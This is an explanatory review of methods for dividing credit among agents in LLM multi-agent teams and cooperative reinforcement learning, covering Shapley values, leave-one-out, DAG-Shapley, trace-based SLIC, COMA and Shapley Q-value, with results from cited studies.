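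If the developer deletes A and reruns the team, B has no date to quote and probably gets the question wrong, so A earns full credit on this question. If B could have found the date another way, the rerun would show that too. Rerunning the team comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "the team without A", but everything after the deletion can change, including things unrelated to A. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* argues that reruns change the context that later agents see and add random variation to the result. It also notes that a list of agents does not fully define a team, since the same agents can do better or worse in a different order or with different routing.

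The paper's alternative needs no counterfactual run. A language model reads the finished trace, starts from the parts of the answer that earned the score, and works backwards to the statements that supported them. The method then lists the smallest sets of agents whose statements were sufficient and divides the score within them. In the example, A and B would each get half, and C would get nothing because its approval supported no part of the answer. This credits A for a contribution that masking misses. But it depends on a language model's judgment of what supported what, and the paper does not claim there is one correct graph. It also measures support rather than necessity, since a statement can support the answer even if the team would have managed without it.

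### Swapping the model

A developer choosing a model for a role needs to know how the models compare in that role, not what happens when the role is removed. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values for this decision. They divided a single agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. An "absent" module still ran, but on a small default model, Llama3-8B, instead of the model under test. They ran all 16 combinations of present and absent modules for nine models on seven groups of tasks, including shopping, mathematics and robot control.

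The credits add up to the gain over an agent made entirely of default modules. On mathematics, for example, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all four modules scored 83.4%, while the all-default agent scored 18.0%. The action module accounted for 44 of the 65 percentage points between them. On operating-system tasks, the reasoning module accounted for most of the gain. Larger models did not always improve on the default. On ticket ordering, replacing all four default modules with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the score from 19.9% to 1.6%.

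Yang and colleagues also used the credits to assemble agents from several models. The combination beat the best single model on four of the seven task groups, with the largest gain on shopping (43.3% against 37.5%). It tied on two and did worse on mathematics (83.8% against 86.6%). High credits are therefore useful for choosing modules, but a module that works well among default modules may not work as well among strong ones from other developers.

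To test how much the default model mattered, they replaced Llama3-8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the robot tasks. The Shapley values changed, as expected, but pairs of models kept the same order in 91.67% of cases for reasoning, 86.11% for action, 72.22% for planning and 58.33% for reflection. Two unrelated rankings would agree on half of all pairs on average, so the reflection ranking was barely more consistent than chance. The paper reports an overall consistency of 85.18%, but the four figures average 77%. Reasoning and action also had the largest effects on success, which probably made their rankings more stable.

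### The agent that nothing runs without

Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks to the others and writes the final answer. If a developer deletes it, the team produces nothing. The usual solution is to give every coalition without the orchestrator a value of zero, which can give the orchestrator credit just for its position in the team.

*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to a team of seven stock-trading agents. Three analysts read market data, three "outlook" agents interpret the analysts' reports, and a trader makes the decision. A coalition can trade only if it contains the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent. Only 49 of the 128 coalitions meet this condition. The other 79 are assigned a value of zero without being run, which saves a lot of computation.

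Suppose all 49 working coalitions perform equally well, whichever analysts and outlook agents they include. If the agents join in random order, the trader completes the first working coalition 9 times out of 14, so it gets 64% of the score and each of the other six agents gets about 6%. The trader would get this share even if it only copied a recommendation from an outlook agent.

Xia and colleagues use the credits to find the weakest agent and rewrite its prompt. Their score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by how much returns vary. It is negative when the team does worse than the risk-free rate. Zero is a defensible value for a team that can't trade, but a team that can trade may score lower. When that happens, the trader gets a large share of a negative score. During one three-month test on Nvidia stock, the team without prompt rewriting had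 a ratio of −2.78. If every working coalition had scored that, the trader's credit would have been −1.79 and everyone else's about −0.17. The method would have picked the trader as the weakest agent purely because of its position, which in a profitable period would have kept it from being picked. Real coalitions do not all score the same, so position won't always decide which agent is picked, but it biases the choice.

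Lu and colleagues measured the effects of an agent's position and its ability separately. Deleting the orchestrator had a Shapley value between −0.16 and −0.34 in every team that had one. Running the orchestrator on another model changed success by between −0.04 and +0.03. The teams needed an orchestrator, but it hardly mattered which of the two models did the job. Tool permissions can have a similar effect. In the programming team, only the "Coder" could edit the solution, so every coalition without it scored zero. Deleting the Coder had a Shapley value of about −0.6 in the two layouts without an orchestrator, while improving its prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03.

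One way around the problem is to keep the indispensable agent in every coalition and divide only what the others add. If B is always present in the three-agent example, A gets 0.4, C gets 0.1, and the 0.4 that B scores alone is not divided. Another way is to replace the agent with a simple substitute instead of deleting it. The system that Lu and colleagues used already has a generic plan for when the orchestrator's own plan is unreadable, and comparing the orchestrator with that plan would measure how good its planning is. SHARP never masks the planner, and gives it a multiple of its workers' average credit, counting negative credits as zero. This avoids the zero-value coalitions, but no counterfactual measures the planner itself. For example, if two workers find the same fact, masking either one changes nothing, and the planner gets no marginal credit for a successful run.

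A value of zero correctly describes what happens when the orchestrator crashes, but it does little to help a developer who will always have an orchestrator and wants to know whether to improve it.

### The same teams under different interventions

Most researchers use only one intervention, so it is hard to tell whether their results would hold under another. Lu and colleagues applied several to the same teams on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting items in a Minecraft-like game), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions with a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). The teams had five specialised agents on PlanCraft and WorkBench, and four on the other two.

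Each team ran in four communication layouts. In the independent layout the agents worked separately, and in the decentralised one they shared their findings with each other. The centralised layout added an orchestrator that handled all communication, and the hybrid layout had both an orchestrator and direct contact between workers. All agents ran on GPT-5.4, and the substitute model was GPT-OSS-120B. For each benchmark, the researchers used 100 tasks to calculate credits and another 200 to test changes to the team, and they ran each configuration three times.

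Their scores have the opposite sign to the usual credit. They define an agent's score as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w_i(S)\,\big[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big]$$

where S is the set of agents that are already in their reference states, and w gives the weight of each set. The bracket is therefore the effect of applying the intervention to agent i. If deleting an agent lowers success by 0.2, its score is −0.2, while its usual credit would be +0.2. For a prompt change, a positive score means that the new prompt helps.

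To measure how concentrated the scores were, Lu and colleagues took each agent's share of the total, ignoring signs, and calculated the entropy of these shares. A value of 1 means that all agents matter equally, and 0 means that only one matters. These are the results for Shapley values on PlanCraft:

| Intervention | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting and rerunning | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
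| Deletion as imagined by a language model | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Swapping the model | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Improving the prompt | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In the layouts with an orchestrator, deleting agents concentrated the scores on a few agents, while swapping models or improving prompts spread them out. Imagined deletions exaggerated this concentration and generally matched actual reruns poorly. In the decentralised layout, however, model swaps gave the most concentrated scores.

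The high entropy values for model swaps are also ambiguous. A value of 0.929 may mean that all six agents' models matter equally, or that none of them matters enough to measure, because entropy ignores the size of the effects. Six scores of pure random error would have an entropy of about 0.85, and the median effect of a swap across all benchmarks was only 0.012, compared with 0.026 for a deletion.

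The choice of substitute model also affects the results. When Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes with 3 to 32 billion parameters in a separate test on PlanCraft, the rankings changed, particularly near the bottom. The smallest substitute did almost nothing useful, so replacing an agent's model with it was much like deleting the agent.

### Which agent should be improved?

Xia and colleagues choose which prompt to rewrite by asking what happens when an agent is deleted. To test this approach, Lu and colleagues first optimised every agent's prompt on a separate set of 100 tasks, then compared three ways of choosing the single agent that would get its new prompt. Choosing by deletion gave an average success rate of 44.2% across benchmarks and layouts. Choosing by the measured effect of the new prompts gave 48.0% with leave-one-out scores and 49.1% with Shapley values. The gap was largest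 on WorkBench, where giving one agent its new prompt raised success by 11 percentage points when the agent was chosen by measured effect and by 4 when it was chosen by deletion. The gap was smaller and less consistent on BrowseComp-Plus.

This is good evidence that an agent's importance and its room for improvement are different things. However, the comparison between the two methods is somewhat uneven. A developer can calculate deletion scores before writing any new prompts, while prompt scores require writing and testing a new prompt for every agent, which makes them closer to a trial of the change than to a forecast. A developer with the resources to optimise all the prompts should use prompt scores, but one who can optimise only one prompt still needs some way to guess which.

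Deletion scores are better suited to deciding which agent to remove. On WorkBench, removing the agent whose deletion looked most beneficial raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, even the best candidate for removal was worth keeping.

An agent's credit depends as much on the score being divided as on the intervention. In the medical audit mentioned earlier, Lu and colleagues replaced one agent's model at a time in a team called MDTeamGPT. The agents' ranking for diagnostic accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking for ethical reasoning. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. The Safety Reviewer was an exception, since replacing its model lowered accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08.

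The accuracy test had only 100 questions, so a change of 0.010 is a single question and the agents' exact order on accuracy is unreliable. The researchers confirmed that the agents' ethics scores were useful. They replaced the models of the three agents that seemed to harm ethical reasoning while adding little to accuracy: the Specialist, the agent that assigns patients to specialists, and a reviewer of the doctors' reasoning. The team's ethics score rose by 4 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed the same. Deleting three agents instead, in order of their ethics scores, lowered the team's ethics score by 4.6 points, so the roles were worth keeping, but with different models.

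## What does it cost to compute, and what do the shortcuts lose?

An exact Shapley value requires a score for every coalition, and each score is an average over many runs. The number of runs is the number of coalitions times the number of tasks times the number of repeats per task. A team of five agents has 2⁵ = 32 coalitions, so 100 tasks with three repeats each require 32 × 100 × 3 = 9,600 runs. Leave-one-out requires scores for only the full team and the five teams with one agent missing, which takes 6 × 100 × 3 = 1,800 runs.

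| Agents | Coalitions | Runs for all coalitions | Runs for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 32 | 9,600 | 1,800 |
| 7 | 128 | 38,400 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 307,200 | 3,300 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 315 million | 6,300 |

The price of a run depends heavily on the task. Lu and colleagues paid about $145 to run every coalition of their WorkBench teams once on 100 office tasks in all four communication layouts. Doing the same on BrowseComp-Plus research questions cost $4,165.

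Training would take far more runs, because it needs credit for each rollout, not just for the team on average. Zarov and colleagues trained organisations of up to nine agents with at least 3,200 rollouts per step. Running all 512 coalitions for each rollout would take about 1.6 million runs per step.

Leave-one-out takes fewer runs than the Shapley value partly because its estimates are noisier. It subtracts one measured success rate from another, while the Shapley value averages many such differences, whose errors partly cancel. With five agents and 300 runs per coalition, the standard error can reach 0.041 for leave-one-out credit but only 0.013 for a Shapley value. Reducing the leave-one-out error to 0.013 would take about 16,900 runs, more than the full Shapley calculation, so leave-one-out saves runs only if a rough estimate is good enough.

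### When exact calculation is hard

If nothing is known about a team in advance, calculating exact Shapley values requires measuring every coalition's score. Each score has a nonzero weight in every agent's Shapley value, so a change in one unmeasured score would change every agent's credit.

Some formulas for v make the Shapley value much easier to compute. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) found that it is easy to compute when the players are points in a network, each link has a weight, and a coalition's value is the total weight of the links inside it. Each link is a joint gain of two players, who split its weight equally, so a player's Shapley value is half the total weight of its links. The three-agent team from earlier would be a game of this kind if B didn't also earn something alone.

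Computing the Shapley value is much harder in weighted voting games, where each player has a number of votes and a coalition scores 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that this problem is #P-complete, as *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik or the Penrose-Banzhaf Power Index* (2024) notes. #P is a class of counting problems, and a fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, but nobody knows one. The difficulty lies in the counting, since scoring a coalition only requires adding up its votes. In a team of language models, even scoring one coalition takes a lot of computation.

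### Sampling orders instead of listing coalitions

The Shapley value is an average over joining orders, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. Permutation sampling works as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the agents and a random task.
2. Run the empty team, then the first agent alone, then the first two together, and so on up to the full team.
3. Credit each agent with the change in score at the moment it joined.
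4. Repeat with new orders and tasks, and average each agent's credits.

The estimates are right on average. Each sampled order gives every agent a credit, and these credits add up to the full team's score minus the empty team's, so the estimates satisfy efficiency however few orders are sampled. They can still violate symmetry, as in the earlier example of two identical agents.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the error. If marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, then after m orders

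$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

where the hat marks the estimate and ε is the error. For an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires m ≥ 2 ln(40)/0.01, or 738 orders. Halving the error takes four times as many. The bound covers one agent at a time, and covering all five agents of a team at once takes 1,060 orders. It also allows for the worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller.

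Sampling 738 orders makes little sense for five agents, who can join in only 120 different orders involving 32 coalitions. Sampling takes 738 × 6 = 4,428 runs, while the same inequality gives the same guarantee for full enumeration with 40 runs per coalition, or 1,280 in total. If every coalition gets the same number of runs, enumeration needs fewer runs than sampling for teams of up to nine agents. For 20 agents, sampling needs only about 15,500 runs, while enumeration would have to cover more than a million coalitions.

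Stratified sampling is one of several techniques that get more out of each sample. It estimates an agent's average contribution separately for each number of teammates already present, from none to all. The Shapley value weights these averages equally, and the first and last each involve only one coalition. In a five-agent team, measuring those two cases directly covers two fifths of the weight, so only coalitions of one to three teammates need sampling.

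Antithetic sampling pairs each order with its reverse. In the three-agent example, the order A, B, C gives the agents 0, 0.8 and 0.1, and the reverse order gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0. The averages are 0.2, 0.65 and 0.05, which are the Shapley values. One such pair of orders gives exact values whenever all joint gains come from pairs of agents, because each partner then joins second in exactly one of the two orders. For the team with two identical retrievers, one pair of orders gives a retriever either 0.2 or 0, but its true value is 0.067.

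Regression-based sampling looks for credits whose sum over each coalition comes as close as possible to that coalition's score. It minimises

$$\sum_{S} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big]^2$$

over all coalitions except the empty and full teams, while requiring the credits to add up to v(N). With every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. With a sample, each coalition's score helps to estimate every agent's credit at once.

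Researchers sometimes use far fewer samples than the bound requires. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) drew five subsets for each agent at each time step of a battle in the video game StarCraft II. A learned model predicted each subset's score, so sampling took little computation. On a map with five units per side, four samples were enough for good results, and they chose five for stability. The bound gives no useful guarantee for five samples, but errors at different time steps can average out over a long training run.

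Li and colleagues concede that their approximation may slightly break efficiency and symmetry. There may be a larger problem, because they describe the subsets only as random. If every subset is equally likely, the estimates approach the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value. Estimating the Shapley value requires drawing the subset's size first, with every size equally likely, and then a subset of that size.

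### Using the structure of the team

Xia and colleagues reduced the computation for HiveMind, their stock-trading team, without sampling. Reports pass only forward, from the analysts to the outlook agents to the trader. Their method, DAG-Shapley, is named after the directed acyclic graph, a network without loops.

Running all 128 coalitions separately takes 448 model calls, since each of the seven agents belongs to 64 of them. Skipping the 79 coalitions that cannot trade reduces this to 217 calls. Xia and colleagues also save every agent's output and reuse it whenever the agent would receive the same input again, which reduces the total to 73. The analysts need only 3 calls, because their input never changes. The outlook agents need 21, because each can receive reports from seven different groups of analysts. The trader needs 49, one for each remaining coalition.

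DAG-Shapley gave the same credits as the full calculation in every case tested. The credits must match if broken teams are worth zero and each agent always gives the same output for the same input.

The assumption about outputs is only approximately true. Xia and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next piece of text, but language models' outputs can still vary at this setting. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a model at temperature 0 judged the same medical answers three times against 206 criteria. Its judgments varied on 11 criteria for the full team's answers, and on 46 for at least one coalition's answers.

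Reusing outputs does not bias the credits when agents' outputs vary from run to run, but it makes a single pass less informative. One analyst's report goes into 28 of the 49 working coalitions, so an unusually bad report affects all 28. Measuring the analyst's typical contribution requires repeating the whole set of 73 calls several times.

The number of calls still grows exponentially. With six analysts, six outlook agents and a trader, the method needs 4,353 calls instead of 53,248, about a twelfth as many, but each further agent in either of the first two layers would roughly double the number. The method is also less useful for teams that discuss a problem over several rounds, because agents that send messages back and forth do not form layers.

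### Reading credit from one trace

The Semantic Shapley Value, from *Semantic Cooperative Games*, assigns credit from a finished trace without rerunning the team. Its algorithm, SLIC, takes the points from a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A language model works backwards from the statements that earned points, labeling each statement along the way as new, preserved from an earlier message, or derived from earlier statements. Each step belongs to the agent that made it, so each chain of steps leading to a scored statement corresponds to a set of agents.

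The algorithm discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient set (Boolean absorption). It then treats each remaining set as enough to earn the points, which defines a value for every coalition. The dividend formula given earlier converts these values into credits.

In the paper's medical example, agent A extracts a patient's signs and symptoms. B infers a heart attack from them and recommends half the usual dose of a blood thinner because the patient weighs 50 kg. C reaches the same diagnosis from the patient's record, and D combines diagnosis and dose into a prescription. The diagnosis earns 10 points, and either A and B together or C alone is enough for it. The dividends are 10 for A and B together, 10 for C alone, and −10 for A, B and C together, so C gets 6.67 points and A and B get 1.67 each.

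The prescription earns 20 points. One chain runs through B's diagnosis and involves A, B and D. Another runs through C's diagnosis but still needs A and B for the dose, so absorption removes it. A, B and D get 6.67 points each, and C gets nothing for the prescription.

The formal definition mistakenly counts a step only when a statement comes from earlier statements, so an agent that introduced decisive new evidence would get no credit for it. Such an agent does get credit in another of the paper's worked examples, which is clearly the intention.

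The paper proves that its credits equal ordinary Shapley values under three conditions. Whether the team meets a criterion must depend only on which agents take part, the trace must show every way of meeting it, and no agent's text may mask another's or depend on the order in which agents speak. The value function recovered from the trace is then the true one, and the rest of the proof is the algebra of dividends.

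The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a trace shows only what the agents did, not what they could have done. Suppose a team has retriever A and solver B but no checker. B alone answers 40% of the questions correctly from memory, and A's documents raise this to 80%. If B always quotes A's document, every right answer looks like joint work in the trace, and splitting the credit equally gives each agent 0.4, but the Shapley values are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B.

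#### A test where the conditions hold

The first test of SLIC used a team designed to meet the conditions. Three agents worked independently on separate parts of a medical question, and the system then combined their answers. The test used 50 cases from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. Scoring every combination of the three answers gave the exact Shapley values. The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

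| Method | Correlation, three agents | Correlation, four agents | Scoring passes per case (three / four agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | 1 | 1 | 7 / 15 |
| SLIC | 0.814 | 0.665 | 1 / 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 0.443 | 4 / 5 |
| A language model estimates the shares directly | 0.479 | 0.499 | 1 / 1 |

SLIC was clearly the best of the low-compute methods, but its correlation fell noticeably with just one more agent. The test also favoured SLIC. The researchers excluded criteria that the judge scored inconsistently, and they used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score the coalitions and analyse the traces, so any peculiar reading of a criterion could affect both sides of the comparison.

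For individual criteria, SLIC recovered the correct logic in 150 of 175 cases. One typical error was missing an alternative way to meet a criterion. In one case, agents A and B both named the tropical disease leishmaniasis, but the criterion said that the symptoms "may indicate" it. The model accepted A's cautious wording and rejected B's definite wording, so A received all the credit. Other errors involved criteria that subtract points. One answer lost points for not opposing a treatment that had too little evidence behind it. None of the three agents had clearly opposed the treatment, but SLIC blamed only B, which had called it a last resort.

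A separate check suggests that the links SLIC finds are mostly real. The researchers took 160 links from other traces, removed the supporting statements, and reran the agent that had made the later statement. This confirmed 149 links. The check did not look for links that SLIC had missed, such as the one to B in the leishmaniasis case.

Replacing the model that analyses the traces changed the links considerably but the agents' ranking much less. With four other models, the agents' ranks correlated with the original ranks at 0.82 to 0.96. For three of those models, the links overlapped by 10% or less, partly because the models split the same reasoning into different steps.

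#### Damaging one agent at a time

The second experiment used teams in which agents did build on each other's work. Four teams of five agents summarised meetings, answered numerical questions, applied legal rules and gave medical safety advice, with 50 cases each. The researchers inserted false content into one agent's output at three levels of severity, or removed the agent and reran the team. They then compared the drops in score with the credits from the undamaged trace.

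Averaged over the four teams, the rank correlation was 0.612 for weak damage, 0.868 for medium and strong damage, and 0.810 for removal. These figures are less precise than they look because each team's correlation comes from only five averages, one per agent. The fifth agent in every team only passed the answer on and had essentially no credit and no effect, so it was always easy to rank. Without it, the average correlation falls to 0.75 for medium damage and 0.65 for removal.

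The largest disagreement came from the medical team. Removing the agent that chose the next step accounted for 78% of the total drop in score across all removals, but SLIC gave that agent only 22% of the credit. The researchers also inserted disruptive instructions in two other teams. In one, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work and received very little credit, but disrupting it caused a large drop in the score. In the other, five agents worked in a chain, and disrupting almost any of them did serious damage, regardless of its credit. SLIC is therefore a reasonable way to find out whose ideas went into an answer, but not to find out which agent could ruin it.

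### Populations of a million agents

Some simulations contain so many agents that even sampling orders is slow. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a method that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of players. Instead of joining one at a time, all agents fade in together. Each agent i has features z, such as its number of followers and posts, and f is a smooth function that turns everyone's features into one score. The credit is

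$$\phi_i = \sum_d (z_{i,d} - z^0_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{i,d}}\big(z^0 + \tau(z - z^0)\big)\,d\tau$$

where d runs over the features, z⁰ is the baseline that stands for absence, and τ rises from 0 to 1 as the agents fade in. The derivative measures how much the score responds to a small change in agent i's feature at that stage, and the integral adds up these responses.

The credits from fading in still add up to the total change in the score, but they don't always match ordinary Shapley values. Suppose two agents contribute 1 and 2, and the score is the cube of their sum, so the total is 27. Fading in gives the agents 9 and 18, while the Shapley value gives them 10 and 17.

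The calculation needs no coalition runs because f is a known formula. For a million users of the social network Bluesky, it took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 900 seconds for permutation sampling with 1,000 samples.

The paper also tested the shortcut of studying a small group instead of the whole population. Accounts in the top 10% of the network by followers received 48% of the credit for activity on one topic in a sample of 100 prominent users, but 24% among all 1.67 million users. The paper proves that one scaling factor can always correct such a difference when the score is a plain average over agents, but not in general.

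A small team that answers questions has no such formula. Its score comes from running the agents, and it is unclear what it would mean for a solver to be 30% present. *Attributing Emergence* also states that its credits describe an agent's share of the score, not what would have happened without that agent. The method suits simulations of large populations with a smooth overall measure, which is a different problem from dividing credit for one answer.

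### Leave-one-out as a stand-in

Many developers only need to know which agents matter most, and leave-one-out may rank them well enough even if its credits are too large or too small. In the three-agent example, its credits are too large but put the agents in the same order as the Shapley values.

Lu and colleagues compared the two rankings across their four benchmarks and four communication layouts, using Spearman's rank correlation, which also equals 1 for identical rankings. The average correlation was 0.82 for deleting agents, 0.77 for improving their prompts, 0.70 for deletions that a language model imagined, and 0.66 for swapping models (the paper's appendix gives 0.63). Individual results ranged from 1.00 in several teams to 0.10 in a WorkBench team with two interchangeable agents. Some of the disagreement is noise. When the researchers reran the same coalitions on PlanCraft, even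 the coalition rankings from the two runs had a correlation of only 0.76 to 0.86.

Leave-one-out scores look closer to Shapley values when the team includes an agent it cannot work without. Suppose an orchestrator leads five workers, and every coalition without the orchestrator scores zero. A worker then adds nothing unless it joins after the orchestrator, which is more likely the later it joins, so its Shapley value depends mostly on large coalitions. Leave-one-out measures only the case in which the worker joins last. That case has a third of the weight among orderings in which the orchestrator joins before the worker, compared with a fifth if the orchestrator were always present.

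Lu and colleagues tested this by recalculating the Shapley values with the essential agent always present. Among the remaining agents, their correlation with leave-one-out scores fell by 0.113 on average. So good agreement in a team with an orchestrator is weak evidence that leave-one-out would correctly rank the agents in a team of equals.

Leave-one-out reduced the number of tokens, the units of text that models process, by a factor of 2.2 to 11.9. For deletions the factor was only 2.2 to 3.3, because most of the coalitions that leave-one-out skips are small and use few tokens. The 11.9 came from swapping models on WorkBench, where the substitute used more tokens but cost less per token. The saving in dollars there was a factor of 5.3.

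The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings were almost equally useful for deciding which agents to change. Lu and colleagues applied each intervention to the top-ranked agent, then to the top two, and so on, and averaged the team's success rate over these stages. Leave-one-out trailed the Shapley value by 0.004 on average and by at most 0.040, against a typical success rate of 0.38. This slightly understates the difference, because the average includes the stages where no agents or all agents were changed, which the ranking can't affect. With teams built on other models, the gap was 0.005, and the two methods ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings, so a developer who plans to change only one agent will usually choose the same one with either method.

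## How is it built into cooperative reinforcement learning?

Even leave-one-out takes too many extra runs for routine use in training. Researchers in cooperative reinforcement learning faced this problem long before teams of language models existed, in games and simulations where several programs act at once and share a reward. Most of their methods replace the extra runs with a learned prediction of the team's reward.

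### From difference rewards to COMA

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards around 2000. Agent i's reward is

$$D^i = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i}, c^i)\big)$$

where s is the current situation, **a** is the joint action of all agents, and cⁱ is the default action that replaces agent i's own. Each agent then learns from its own D by any ordinary method. As explained earlier, D favors the same actions as the team's reward, whatever the default.

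The second term is often hard to obtain. In a simple simulation, a researcher can reset the world to the same state and replay the step with the default action. Foerster and colleagues point out that this is impossible in the video game StarCraft, as it is in the real world. Earlier researchers had learned an approximation of the reward function instead, but they still had to choose the default action.

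COMA also relies on a learned function but needs no default. Its central critic is a network that takes the overall situation and the teammates' actions as input and predicts the team's future reward for each action agent i could take. The agent's advantage is the prediction for the action it took minus a baseline, which is the average prediction over all its possible actions. Five units with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the network needs only ten outputs, and a single pass gives the whole baseline. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic.

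### Why the baseline leaves the gradient unbiased

Subtracting something from an agent's reward could push its training in the wrong direction. COMA's baseline doesn't, because it is the same whichever action the agent took. Let b be the baseline in a given situation, with the teammates' actions fixed. Its average contribution to agent i's gradient is

$$b\sum_a \pi^i(a)\,\nabla\log\pi^i(a) = b\sum_a \nabla\pi^i(a) = b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi^i(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

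The first step uses the fact that the gradient of a function's logarithm is the function's gradient divided by its value. The last step works because an agent's action probabilities add up to 1 whatever its weights are.

For example, suppose the checker C checks with probability 0.8 and otherwise writes "looks fine" without checking, and one weight controls this probability through a logistic function. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for a check and −0.8 for "looks fine". The baseline's average contribution is 0.8 × 0.2 × b − 0.2 × 0.8 × b, which is zero.

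Only the critic's prediction for the whole team remains, so with an accurate critic, COMA moves the weights in the same direction on average as a shared reward would, but with less noise. If a teammate makes a very good move, the prediction for agent i's action and the baseline tend to rise together, so the difference between them changes much less.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that a baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's action. This condition is easy to meet when agents act simultaneously, but a baseline that includes teammates' replies to agent i, as in the masked runs described earlier, violates it.

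Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as it could shoot. All agents received the same reward, based on damage, kills and victory. The table gives average win rates in percent.

| Units on each side | Hand-written strategy | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
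|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns are the best test of the counterfactual baseline. Both methods use a central critic, but the ordinary baseline is a prediction for the situation that does not depend on the teammates' actions. COMA's baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points, although on the two marine maps the gain was slightly smaller than its margin of error. Centralising the critic added more than COMA's baseline did on three of the four maps. On the last map, COMA did worse on average than a simple strategy of running into range and attacking one enemy at a time.

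COMA compares the full team with a version in which one agent behaves as usual, so, like leave-one-out, it considers only the case where all the other agents are present. Its credits also do not add up to the team's reward. The first Shapley methods were designed to change both properties.

### Shapley Q-value

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended cooperative games to Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which actions bring rewards and lead to new situations. A coalition's value is the largest total reward it could collect over time, with later rewards discounted. An agent's Shapley Q-value is its average marginal contribution to these values when it takes a particular action.

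Their algorithm, SQDDPG, learns the marginal contributions directly. Learning the values of two coalitions and subtracting one from the other would, they say, be difficult and unstable. The network takes as input the situation and the actions of agent i and of the teammates who joined before it, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions. The credit is an average over M coalitions from random joining orders:

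$$Q_i(s,a^i) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\hat\Phi_i\big(s,\mathbf{a}_{C_k\cup\{i\}}\big)$$

where Φ̂ is the network's estimate of the marginal contribution. The environment supplies only the team's reward r, so the trainer adjusts the networks to reduce the error in the sum of the credits:

$$\Big(r + \gamma\sum_i Q_i(s',a'^i) - \sum_i Q_i(s,a^i)\Big)^2$$

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and actions. Each agent's policy then shifts towards actions that raise its own credit.

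The error depends only on the total, so if the team's return is 0.9, credits of 0.6 and 0.3 fit as well as 0.3 and 0.6. Wang (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the networks also don't have to agree. For instance, they could estimate that A is worth 0 alone and B adds 0.9, but that B is worth 0.4 alone and A adds 0.4. The pair would then be worth 0.9 in one order and 0.8 in the other. Wang warns that such inconsistencies break efficiency and fairness, and proposes learning one value function for all coalitions and subtracting its outputs.

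Wang, Zhang and colleagues claim that the Shapley value always lies in the core, which is true of convex games. But the condition they state for convexity is only superadditivity. As the two-retriever team showed, superadditivity does not guarantee that the Shapley value lies in the core.

They ran experiments in three small simulations. In the first, three agents had to reach three targets. Sampling more coalitions sped up learning, but a single coalition per estimate eventually did nearly as well, so they used one in the other two experiments.

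The second had three predators chasing one prey. SQDDPG learned fastest and, by the end of training, caught the prey in about 25 turns. To check whether its credits were sensible, the researchers correlated each predator's credit with the inverse of its distance to the prey. The correlation was 0.32, against 0.13 for COMA and about 0.01 for MADDPG, whose critics predict the shared reward. They conclude that the credit is fair, but at a correlation of 0.32, inverse distance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in credit. Closeness is also an imperfect measure of contribution, because a distant predator may be blocking an escape route.

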